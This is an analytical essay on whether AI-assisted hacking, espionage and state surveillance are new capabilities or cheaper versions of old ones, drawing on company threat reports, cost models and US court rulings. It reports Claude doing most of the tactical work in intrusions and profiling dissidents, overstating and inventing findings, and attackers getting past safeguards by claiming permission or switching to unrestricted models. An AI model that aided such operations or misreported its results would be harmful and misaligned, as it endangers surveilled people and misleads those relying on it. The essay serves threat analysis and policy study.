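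Much of this was possible with older tools. A pattern search finds social security numbers, which all have nine digits, and a keyword search finds files that mention salaries or donors. Someone with basic accounting knowledge can read a balance sheet and suggest a ransom. A gang with a few such members could have done all of it, so the analysis itself was not new. But one person would have struggled to read the files of 17 organisations in a month and write a different threat for each. Anthropic concluded that a single operator could now have the impact of a whole criminal team. The company did not report how many victims paid, so it is unclear whether the tailored threats worked better than standard ones.

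Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying campaign that the company detected in mid-September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to target about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. At one technology company, Claude searched the databases, identified proprietary information and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. In an example of this kind of data theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and the human operator for 5 to 20 minutes, mostly to review a summary and approve what to take.

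A state intelligence service already has analysts who can sort stolen documents, so this mainly saved time and labour. The group relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, and Anthropic described the group's own software as focused on "integration rather than novel capabilities". The group also had to check Claude's work, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery.

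Later cases involved more data. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic wrote that the Russian espionage group whose agents rebuilt detected malware had also used AI to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. But a large volume of data does not show that AI made an operation possible. A suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and access keys that developers had left there by mistake. The search used an existing scanning program running on ten rented computers. Claude may have helped set this up, but the search itself was ordinary data processing.

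### Profiling people

In the overview of its September 2026 report, Anthropic says that a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs once comprised many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* repeats this claim. The report's case study, however, describes only one operator, who probably ran a religious-affairs desk and used Claude in place of a team of analysts. It gives no figures for the earlier staff or their output.

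The operator had Claude read sources in several languages and fill in Chinese-language templates on Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Each template had fields for the person's China-related activities, any scandals, and "grab handles", meaning weaknesses that officials could exploit. Older software could have collected the sources and roughly translated them, but someone would have had to read them to fill in the last two fields.

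If the overview is right, people used to do this work, so it was not new to the unit. But the cost of analysts would have limited how many people the unit could investigate. Suppose, using invented figures, that an office now completes 2,000 investigations a month and that each would take an analyst three hours. That work would occupy about 38 full-time analysts. An office that could never have hired that many can now investigate people it would once have ignored, and the targets here included private citizens as well as senior clergy. However, the number of dossiers doesn't show how accurate they are.

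In the Syrian case, the chat messages probably came with some structured data. Exported chats usually record the sender, time and group, so older software could have shown who belonged to the same groups. It could also have matched accounts that shared a phone number. Keyword searches and machine translation would have found some messages about debt or family. But the operator also wanted to know who might be disillusioned and who had relatives in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where most Uyghurs live. Chinese officials could pressure those relatives. Finding these people required understanding what the messages implied, and Claude added most to this part of the work. Anthropic says that the operator tried to recruit informants, but does not say whether anyone agreed.

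Older methods could have done more of the work in an Iranian case. Two linked units, which Anthropic associated with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies, used 16 Claude accounts. One unit ran a social-network analysis of 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Such an analysis typically counts how often accounts reply to, mention or repost one another, then ranks them by their connections. Researchers were doing this with ordinary software long before frontier models existed. Claude could write the analysis code for people who lacked the skill, and could judge individual posts better than older programs, but an agency with one competent data analyst could have produced a similar list.

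Anthropic also banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The user gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time, and Claude estimated each writer's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating. In February 2023, the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described a leaked brochure for an S2T product with very similar capabilities. The company was therefore advertising this kind of profiling before today's models existed, although the brochure is not evidence that the product worked well.

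### How much reading did the models replace?

The table roughly estimates reading time to help show which of these operations a small team could have managed. It assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, as Anthropic did in its own tests. The lengths of the articles and messages are guesses. The second row comes from an influence operation that Anthropic linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition movement. The operators used Claude to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

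| Material | Assumed length | Reading time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 30 news articles a day, for Chinese government briefings | 800 words each | 48 to 96 minutes a day |
| 51,944 archived chat messages | 15 words each | 52 hours |
| 155,216 tweets | 20 words each | 207 hours |
| One gigabyte of plain text | 6 characters per word | About 11,000 hours |

One person could have read the tweets in about five working weeks, and the news articles in less than two hours a day. In the briefing operation, an operator had Claude score the articles for political sensitivity, replace terms the Chinese government disliked and format the result for officials. Anthropic says the operation was unusual in how it used AI as part of the government bureaucracy, but was not "displaying any novel capabilities".

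The last row is different. If only 1% of a 100-gigabyte theft is plain text, reading that text would take one person more than five working years. The attacker would use searches to discard most of the files first, and a model would probably do the same. The model's advantage depends on how much remains after the search, and none of the companies has published that figure for a real theft.

### Help that is not data processing

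Some of the most serious cases involve help with other kinds of work. A consultant in Mali, probably working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The platform can produce a dossier on any phone number, and the consultant had the warrant check removed from the part that writes the dossiers. The platform uses other models on local computers for the later analysis, so Anthropic could ban the consultant's account but could not shut the platform down.

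Claude mainly helped with engineering. It helped build the software that made the data processing possible, but did not process the data itself. Governments have long been able to buy interception equipment, and Mali could presumably have hired a team of programmers. The system was therefore not new, and perhaps not beyond the state's reach, but building it without Claude would have been a very large project for one consultant.

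Models also let people hold conversations they could not have managed alone. The operator in the Syrian case had Claude play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the messages for mistakes in dialect, military terms and psychology. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, while hired workers handled video calls. Fraudsters could already do this with scripts and large staffs, but the model needed no script and did most of the writing.

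Finding flaws in software is a third kind of help. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had AI agents examine network equipment around the clock, and one of its projects found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. The French-speaking hacktivist who built the search service for leaked records also used Claude to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program for running websites, and got into at least four sites. Anthropic can still call the attacks in its report familiar, because attackers have always searched web software for undiscovered flaws.

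Finally, agents can run much of an intrusion themselves. After breaking into a software company, another suspected ShinyHunters affiliate took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Shao notes that this automation makes smaller companies worth attacking too. But an attack that needs little supervision is not necessarily more harmful. Anthropic found that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, and that people still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

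### More known flaws, but no clear rise in attacks

If a lack of flaws to exploit were holding attackers back, they should attack more when many new flaws are suddenly published. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) tests this using Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. The project gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software and in open-source programs. Mosk compared 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms that could not use the model.

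Before the launch, the Glasswing firms each published about 29 flaws a month on average. Afterward, they published about 36 more a month than expected from the comparison with Chinese firms. Flaws found by their own staff rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm. The increase was largest among flaws that could do the most damage.

Publishing a flaw helps defenders, who can install the fix, but it also tells attackers what to look for in systems that nobody has updated. Even so, the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change significantly. Both before and after the launch, attackers exploited, within three months of publication, about 6.5 of the flaws that the 13 firms published each month. A rough calculation shows what this does to the share:

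Before: 6.5 ÷ (13 × 29) = 1.7%

After: 6.5 ÷ (13 × 65) = 0.8%

The share falls because the total is larger, not because attackers exploited fewer flaws. Mosk treats the fall as suggestive, partly because only 13 firms had access.

The study suggests that something other than the supply of known flaws limited attackers. Researchers and others published working exploit code for about the same share of flaws as before, so attackers also had more code available, but they did not use more of it. Mosk suggests that attackers may have limited capacity and choose the flaws that promise the best return. If so, a tool that only adds to the list of known flaws adds less risk than the number of flaws it finds would suggest.

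Successful exploitation is rare, so the study's data can rule out a doubling in the number of exploited flaws but not a moderate rise or fall. More importantly, the attackers had no access to Mythos Preview, which defenders got first, so the study cannot show what would happen if both sides had such a powerful model. If a lack of time and skilled staff holds attackers back, a model that does the work of an intrusion could remove that constraint.

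### Familiar methods, done faster

Google's threat reports describe attackers rapidly changing how they use AI, but mostly to commit familiar crimes. In February 2026, Google described groups using AI to research their targets faster and to write phishing messages that build rapport. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers using models on an "industrial scale." According to CyberInsider, the group's autumn findings included a criminal who used several AI agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. The speed of that operation was new, although criminals have stolen passwords for decades.

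ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, thinks it is safe to assume that all such attackers now use AI in some way and have benefited from it. In November, the group wrote that attackers were increasingly moving from simple prompts to systems of several autonomous agents. Attackers also seem to be experimenting with less familiar methods. An earlier Google report described malware that can use AI to change its own code during an attack to avoid detection. This has a precedent, since viruses that disguise themselves by altering their code date from about 1990, although those followed fixed rules.

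OpenAI's 2025 report found no new tactics in the cyber operations it covered, but it dealt with weaker models than today's. OpenAI's more recent reports mostly concern propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes an elaborate campaign around a supposed expert institute. The campaign seems to have reached relatively few people.

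OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* followed in October and described a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that used invented journalists. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the Russian operators set up a fake research centre, but local employees who apparently believed it was genuine produced much of its published research. These cases support the continuity view for propaganda, because the operators used AI alongside older methods of deception. They provide less evidence about the analysis of large bodies of data, which requires a model to read more than it writes.

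Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but has not fundamentally changed whom governments target. This supports the continuity view, as does his company's report, in which nearly all the operations targeted groups that the same governments had long pursued. But AI may let governments watch more people within those groups, such as the whole congregation of a banned church rather than only its leaders.

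Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) has the broadest set of figures. The company matched the activity of 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of known attack methods. About 67% of the accounts had used AI to prepare for attacks, for example by writing malicious software, and only 6.5% had used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. But attackers were starting to use AI more for later and harder stages of an intrusion. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

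The results fit the continuity view partly because Anthropic based the comparison on a catalogue of known methods, which can only show how often attackers use those methods. The 2025 Chinese espionage campaign used 30 techniques from the catalogue, about the same number as many medium-risk attackers, yet it received the highest possible score under Anthropic's own risk system. Anthropic notes that the catalogue has no entry for an AI agent that links the steps together and decides what to do next. None of the campaign's separate steps was new, but a good deal about it was new if the way of combining them matters.

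### How much does the attacker's own skill matter?

People who warn about AI often argue that it lets unskilled attackers do what only experts could do before. Some of the best evidence on this comes from the attackers' own computers, where coding programs such as Claude Code and Cursor keep logs of what users ask. The security research group Cisco Talos collected many of these logs. Biasini (2026) reports in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* that the attackers mainly used AI to write malicious software, expand criminal operations and look for flaws.

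Attackers' existing skill largely determined how much they gained from AI. Novices could produce malicious programs that technically worked, but these did little, and the novices couldn't do much to improve them. Experts got sophisticated results from the same kinds of tools. The models' safeguards made little difference to either group, because attackers often got past them by saying they had permission. When a model refused one attacker's task, the attacker switched to a model without restrictions, which completed it.

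In September 2026, Anthropic drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. In its study of 832 accounts, the least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. These similar counts seem to support Anthropic's conclusion, but they cover what people attempted, and a novice who has an AI agent try 16 techniques may still fail with all of them. Talos looked at what attackers managed to build.

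Users' own skills also seem to have mattered in Anthropic's cases. The two undergraduates in the group that looked for flaws in network equipment were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company. According to Anthropic, the people who used Claude to develop weapons software already had expertise in the hardware. The operator in the Syrian case seems to have known what to look for in a potential informant, but not how to speak to one in Arabic. In cases like these, a model supplied a missing skill to someone who already had most of the others, which can be decisive but is different from turning a complete novice into an expert.

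The Talos finding may apply less to searching messages than to writing software. A novice who asks for a program has to recognise bad code, whereas someone who wants to know which members of a chat group are in debt can ask in ordinary language and check a few answers by reading the messages. This is a guess, since the three main uses Talos identified do not include analysing personal data.

### What the record leaves out

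Each AI company sees mainly what happens on its own platform. Anthropic could watch the consultant in Mali design a surveillance system, but not the intelligence service using it. Klein told Axios that some attackers had moved to open models after his company's safeguards or bans hindered them too much. The developer of an open-weight model may never learn how people use it. Google sees more because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates break-ins, but those investigators have to infer from traces whether the attacker used AI. Talos saw logs from several companies' products, but only where attackers had failed to protect or delete them.

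The companies also choose which cases to publish. If 1,000 people misuse a model, 990 of them in routine ways, and the company describes only the other ten, readers may think that misuse is mostly novel. The study of 832 accounts is broader, but Anthropic included only banned accounts for which it had enough detail, and attackers who use AI for long and complicated operations leave more detail. If Anthropic became better at spotting such operations during the year, the share of higher-risk accounts could have risen without any change in what attackers did. The most careful attackers may never appear in the record, which would bias it in the other direction.

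Even perfect records of what attackers did with AI would not show what they would have done without it. The religious-affairs case comes closest to a before-and-after comparison, because one office replaced many teams of analysts. To calculate uplift from it, a researcher would need to know how many dossiers the earlier teams produced, how good those dossiers were and what software the teams had. The operation might also have shrunk for other reasons, such as a budget cut. In the Iranian case, nobody outside the unit knows whether its staff would otherwise have read the tweets themselves, bought a commercial program, used another company's model or given up.

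The effects on victims are often just as hard to establish. In another Chinese case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but a user connected with the police got round the refusal, and Claude wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". This could mean stopping them from submitting petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning or monitoring their movements. Anthropic could see the guidance but does not report whether the police acted on it or had already listed the same ten people themselves.

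## Does a large fall in cost amount to a new capability?

In many of the recorded cases, a model did work that people could have done if the attacker had hired enough of them. On the continuity view, this only saves the attacker money, while on the novelty view, a large enough saving allows attacks that nobody would otherwise have carried out. Researchers who study the economics of crime and judges who rule on police surveillance have also had to decide when a difference in cost counts as more than a saving.

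### When an attack pays

An attacker who wants money has a reason to attack when the expected return is greater than the cost:

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is what the target is worth to the attacker, and C is the cost of trying. Dividing C by p gives the break-even value, below which a target is not worth attacking. Suppose, using invented figures, that each attempt costs $500 because someone has to read the victim's files, and that half of the attempts succeed. The break-even value is $500 ÷ 0.5 = $1,000. If a model does the reading for $4 and the success rate stays the same, the break-even value falls to $4 ÷ 0.5 = $8.

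The number of extra people at risk depends on how many targets there are at each value. If the number of targets worth at least V is proportional to 1/V, ten times as many are worth at least $100 as at least $1,000. The break-even value has fallen to 1/125 of what it was, so under this assumption 125 times as many targets would be worth attacking. More generally, if the number is proportional to 1/V^a, it rises by a factor of 125^a.

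| a | Rise in worthwhile targets if the break-even value falls to a hundredth | Rise if it falls from $1,000 to $8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 11 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 125 times |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | About 1,400 times |

The real values of targets need not follow any of these curves. If every target were worth $200, a fall in the cost of an attack from $500 to $4 would make all of them worth attacking. If every target were worth $3, the same fall would change nothing. It can therefore expose a whole class of people or nobody, depending on whether many targets have values between the old cost and the new one.

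The number of potential victims can also grow much more than the amount attackers can take. Suppose that a is 1, that 1,000 targets are worth at least $1,000, and that none is worth more than $1 million. Those 1,000 are worth about $6.9 million in total. The fall in cost adds 124,000 targets worth about $39 each on average, or $4.8 million in total. Attackers then have 125 times as many targets but only about 70% more to gain. An insurer might call that growth in an existing problem, while the 124,000 people who were not worth attacking before might reasonably call it new.

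### Attacks tailored to each victim

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a similar model to argue that AI changes which attacks are worth making. They say attackers have until now had to choose between breadth and depth. Ransomware is broad because it locks everyone's files and demands payment whatever the files contain, whereas experts may spend months on a deep attack against a single target, such as a bank. Most people probably have something on their computers that they would pay more to keep private than to get back, but finding it on a million computers would take far too many people to read the files.

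To test whether a model could do this reading, the researchers used half a million emails sent or received by 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. They first searched for passwords. A conventional tool for detecting sensitive data found just over 300, with a precision just below 70%, and a language model found over 600, with a precision above 95%. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run, while the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the model was worth the extra money if a password would sell for more than 40 cents, assuming that removing false results costs nothing. They don't regard this as a fundamentally new attack.

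Their second test was closer to blackmail. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person was writing to. One man discussed groceries with one woman and secret meetings with another, and the model inferred that he was having an affair with a colleague. No single keyword would have revealed this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model that reliably found the affair, and processing all the emails with it would have cost several thousand dollars.

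If the cost was $3,000, the affair was the only secret worth using, and half of such victims would pay, the blackmailer would need to demand more than $6,000 to profit. That would be a poor business, and the researchers more or less concede this when they write that some of their attacks are still too expensive to scale widely. But a person reading the emails at one minute each would need about 8,300 hours, which would cost about $167,000 at $20 an hour. In this collection of emails, AI cost at least 40 times as much as older software for a task that both could do, but perhaps a fiftieth as much as human readers for a task that the software couldn't do.

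Older software also did badly with unfamiliar material. When Carlini and colleagues translated a sample of the emails, the conventional tool found 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, less than a tenth as many as in English. The language model's results varied by about 6% between languages. In scanned government files about the assassination of John F. Kennedy, a model found 708 genuine social security numbers, compared with 142 for the conventional tools.

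Carlini and colleagues expected criminals to gain most, because states "already have all the resource they could need". Within months of their paper's publication, the extortionist who used Claude Code against 17 organisations was writing a different threat for each victim. The religious-affairs case suggests that states also gain when they are short of analysts.

### How fast is the price falling?

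If a $3,000 analysis soon costs $20, the blackmailer's business goes from poor to good. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates how quickly this might happen. Roodman and Bye tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it had fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

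The cost of reaching a given test score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to about 5-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye warn that test scores are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied what buyers pay and reached a very different result. Zhu collected more than 21,000 advertised prices for AI models and found that, after adjusting for quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. But the price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models reason at length before they answer, and their token use rose faster than the price per token fell.

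The table applies these rates to an analysis that costs $3,000 today.

| Yearly change in price | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 13-fold | $231 | $18 | $1.37 |
| Falls by 0.73 log points | $1,446 | $697 | $336 |
| No change | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

If an existing model already does an attacker's task well, the attacker can wait for a cheaper model of the same quality. The first row is therefore probably more accurate for sorting stolen emails. An attacker who always needs the newest reasoning model may save little or nothing. This makes forecasts of when an attack will become profitable very uncertain, even if everyone agrees on what it costs now.

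### Privacy that depended on expense

The US Supreme Court dealt with the same problem in 1989, in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. Journalists had asked the FBI for its summary of one man's arrests and convictions. Much of the information was already public in the files of courts and local police stations. The Court still held that the FBI could withhold the summary, because there was a "vast difference" between records scattered around the country and a computerised summary in one place. It used the term "practical obscurity" for the privacy that scattering had protected. Its reasoning was a legal version of the mosaic effect, in which a collection can be private even if nothing in it is secret.

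*United States v. Jones* (2012) concerned a GPS tracker that police had attached to a suspect's car for 28 days. The Supreme Court had ruled in the 1980s that people could not expect privacy in their movements on public roads, where anyone may watch them. All nine justices agreed that the tracking was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The majority opinion relied on the physical attachment of the device, but five justices also thought that tracking someone for so long invaded privacy in itself. Justice Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have required a large team, so the police would have done it only in an unusually important investigation.

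In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court adopted much of this reasoning. Police had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records from his phone companies without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search, which generally requires a warrant. Chief Justice Roberts noted that phone tracking is "remarkably easy, cheap, and efficient" compared with older methods.

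These rulings show that judges can treat a large fall in cost as a change in kind, even when each observation was lawful before. They are weaker evidence on whether a capability is new, because the Court was deciding what limits to place on the government, and the Fourth Amendment does not bind a blackmailer or a foreign intelligence service.

### A tenfold rule

The justices in *Jones* did not say how large a fall in cost has to be. Alito wrote only that police had surely crossed the line before four weeks were up. The legal scholar Orin Kerr complained that nobody had explained how to apply the reasoning to other cases. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, tried to supply a number. (Alito had joked that only a very tiny constable, hidden in a coach for weeks, could have done the same job in the eighteenth century.)

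They estimated what the FBI would spend to track one person, with an agent's time at $50 an hour.

| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five cars following in secret | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS tracker | $0.36 | $240 |
| Location data from a phone company | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

Beepers cut the cost of following a car by more than half, but still required two agents on duty at all times. GPS needed agents only to fit and remove the tracker, and cost about a three-hundredth as much as tracking with a beeper. Bankston and Soltani proposed that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs at most a tenth as much as the previous one, though they admit that choosing ten is somewhat arbitrary. The rule fits the Supreme Court's decisions, which allowed beepers on public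 roads but not the GPS tracker.

Whether AI meets the rule's threshold depends on what it replaces. If an investigator paid $50 an hour takes three hours to identify a forum user, the work costs $150, and an agent that does it for $4 is 37 times cheaper. If the investigator needs only half an hour, the agent is about six times cheaper, which falls short of the threshold. AI is no cheaper than the conventional software in the Enron password test.

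Bankston and Soltani also left out the cost of reviewing the location data. That was reasonable for GPS, which made collection cheap. Language models mainly lower the cost of review, so a court that counted only the cost of collection would find almost no change.

Another difficulty is that the rule compares each technique only with the one before it. Two successive techniques, each five times cheaper than the last, would make surveillance 25 times cheaper, though neither would break the rule. And if the price of a given quality of AI really falls 13-fold a year, it passes a new tenfold mark about every 11 months, and it would be odd to say that a new capability appears each time. A tenfold fall is a useful warning that an old protection may have gone, but someone still has to check whether anybody was relying on that protection.

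An older objection is that such a rule punishes the police for being efficient, and that if an officer may watch one car, a machine should be allowed to watch a thousand. The Supreme Court made the first point in *United States v. Knotts*, a 1983 case about a tracking beeper, but left open whether different principles might apply to round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen. Bankston and Soltani reply that greater efficiency is welcome but that a sudden, radical increase in police power needs new limits. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, made a related point in 2007, writing that the new technologies permit "wholesale surveillance" that had previously been too expensive.

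### The dispute over purchased data

In early 2026, this argument became part of a public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Their $200 million contract, signed in July 2025, barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, explained why the company would not agree to the department's terms. The US government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Amodei argued that powerful AI can assemble such "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a complete picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale. He objected that this is legal only because the law has not kept up with AI.

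The disagreement was fairly narrow. In *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, Bang and Gallagher cite a *New York Times* report that Anthropic had agreed to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the US foreign intelligence surveillance law. Anthropic refused to let the government use the model on bulk commercial data about Americans, where the rules are looser. A 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence found that agencies treated such data as publicly available and so thought they didn't need a warrant, even though the data could reveal intimate details.

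One reply is that none of this began with AI. Senator Ron Wyden wrote in a letter, quoted by Bang and Gallagher, that the tax authority, the FBI and the border agency had all bought location or browsing data. Analytics companies already combined data for the government, and Anthropic had worked with the Pentagon through one of them, Palantir, since 2024. Some experts also doubted that the military wanted to do what Anthropic feared. Nazzaro's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called the suggestion "crazy", and that a researcher at Georgetown University thought it unlikely given the limits in US law. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios for *AI's mass surveillance problem* that the dispute was more about personalities and politics than policy.

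On the other side, Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists told Nazzaro that the limit on surveillance used to be collecting data and is now analysing it. David Bader, a computer scientist, said that building profiles of millions of Americans from billions of data points used to be computationally impractical. Bader's claim seems too strong, because location records and contact lists are structured data, and older software could have assembled much of the picture that Amodei describes. A model adds most when the records need interpretation, for example to decide that a series of visits suggests an illness or a meeting with a journalist, and when no programmer is available to write the searches.

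The analysis can be new even if the purchases are lawful. Amodei argues that the law allowed the purchases when few people could make full use of the data, much as the law before *Jones* allowed police to follow any car because they could afford to follow only a few. Congress could require warrants for such purchases. The House passed a bill to do so in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up.

The courts have also not settled whether AI analysis of purchased data is a new kind of surveillance. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on separate laws. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of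 Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, and Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk under a 2018 procurement law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court was not deciding the surveillance question, so Anthropic's defeat is not evidence against Amodei's claim.

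### Following people and listening to them

Bruce Schneier had already drawn a more useful distinction, between surveillance and spying, in a 2023 essay. A private detective who puts someone under surveillance reports where the person went, whom they met and what they bought, while one who spies on the person plants a bug and reports what they said. Schneier argued that the internet had made mass surveillance possible, because phones and websites record people's movements and contacts automatically, but that mass spying remained impractical because a person had to listen to or read the conversations. He argued that AI removes that limit by summarising the conversations.

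Schneier's distinction between surveillance and spying fits the limits of the older methods. It also shows why the purchased-data dispute is an awkward test of the novelty view. Location and browsing records fall mainly under surveillance, while the messages in the Syrian case fall under spying.

Spying on a million people by reading all their words would take 125,000 readers working eight-hour shifts. This assumes that each person says and writes 15,000 words a day, which take an hour to read at 250 words a minute. Governments could search for keywords instead, but they would have to know which words to look for.

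Carlini and colleagues had a model search 680 recordings of Enron phone calls and meetings, about 23 hours of audio, for incriminating remarks. It found three clear cases, including one in which traders seemed to be inventing a reason to shut down a power plant. The run cost at most $15, or about 65 cents per hour of audio. An FBI agent at $50 an hour would cost about 76 times as much, well past the tenfold threshold. The researchers do not report how many incriminating calls the model missed, so this compares only cost, not quality.

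### Costs that remain

A fall in the cost of reading matters less if reading was only part of the expense. If the attacker whose cost fell from $500 to $4 must also spend $300 to break into each victim's computer, the total falls from $800 to $304, and the break-even value from $1,600 to $608. If a is 1, the number of worthwhile targets then rises by a factor of 2.6 instead of 125. Carlini and colleagues start their blackmail scenario after the attacker has already broken in, so their figures exclude the cost of the break-in. The argument from cost applies best to data that attackers already have or can get in bulk, such as a large leak, a public forum or a broker's files, where access costs almost nothing per person.

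Acting on the results also takes work. Suppose access is free but each successful attack needs $50 of human labour, perhaps to negotiate with the victim and collect the money. The break-even value becomes C ÷ p + $50, so it falls from $1,050 to $58, and the number of worthwhile targets rises 18-fold. Even if AI were free, the number would rise only 21-fold. Models can do some of this work too, as the fake personas on dating apps and the drafted messages in the Syrian case show, but a secret police force still needs officers to question the people on its list.

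False matches also add to the cost. Carlini and colleagues argue that errors hardly matter to a criminal, because if 10% of attempts fail, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. That holds when a failed attempt costs nothing and most attempts succeed, but less well when searching for something rare, such as terrorists among millions of people. When the researchers had a model search a million web images for private financial documents, it flagged 210, of which only 12 were genuine. At about a cent per image, each genuine document cost more than $800, before counting the time spent checking the other 198. They conclude that this attack is not yet profitable.

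Defenders' costs fall as well. Garg and Dev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, suggest that AI will narrow the gap between attackers and defenders, whichever has the advantage now. They expect defenders to gain more where a single employee's mistake lets an attacker in, and attackers to gain more where they have to get past several barriers in a row. They offer no data for this hypothesis. In the break-even model, a defence would have to cut the attacker's success rate from 50% to 0.4% to bring the break-even value back up from $8 to $1,000.

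Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that a shortage of skilled labour has limited attacks more than any shortage of vulnerable targets, and that fear of arrest has deterred some skilled people. Poorly defended companies have survived partly through a kind of practical obscurity, because nobody found them worth attacking. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used two-factor authentication. Better defensive AI will not help poorly defended companies much if they don't install it, and Murphy and Stone expect many to invest only after attackers have done serious damage.

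### Are more people being attacked?

If attacks on low-value targets have become profitable, more ordinary people should eventually become victims, but there is little sign of this so far. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compares polls that Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos ran in June and September 2026, and finds no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident.

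The website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 80 published reports of AI-assisted attacks for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. In 79 of the 2026 cases, AI reportedly carried out part of the attack itself, compared with 13 in 2025. But the site counts what companies, governments and journalists chose to publish, and they pay more attention to AI than they used to.

The polls are better evidence about ordinary victims, though three months is a short time for criminals to change how they work. The break-even model identifies attacks that would be profitable, but attackers may take years to notice them or may prefer the richer targets they already have. The polls also cannot measure the kind of harm Schneier describes. People usually find out when a thief empties their bank account, but they may not know that a model has searched their old messages for weaknesses.

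## Which earlier tools should uplift be measured against?

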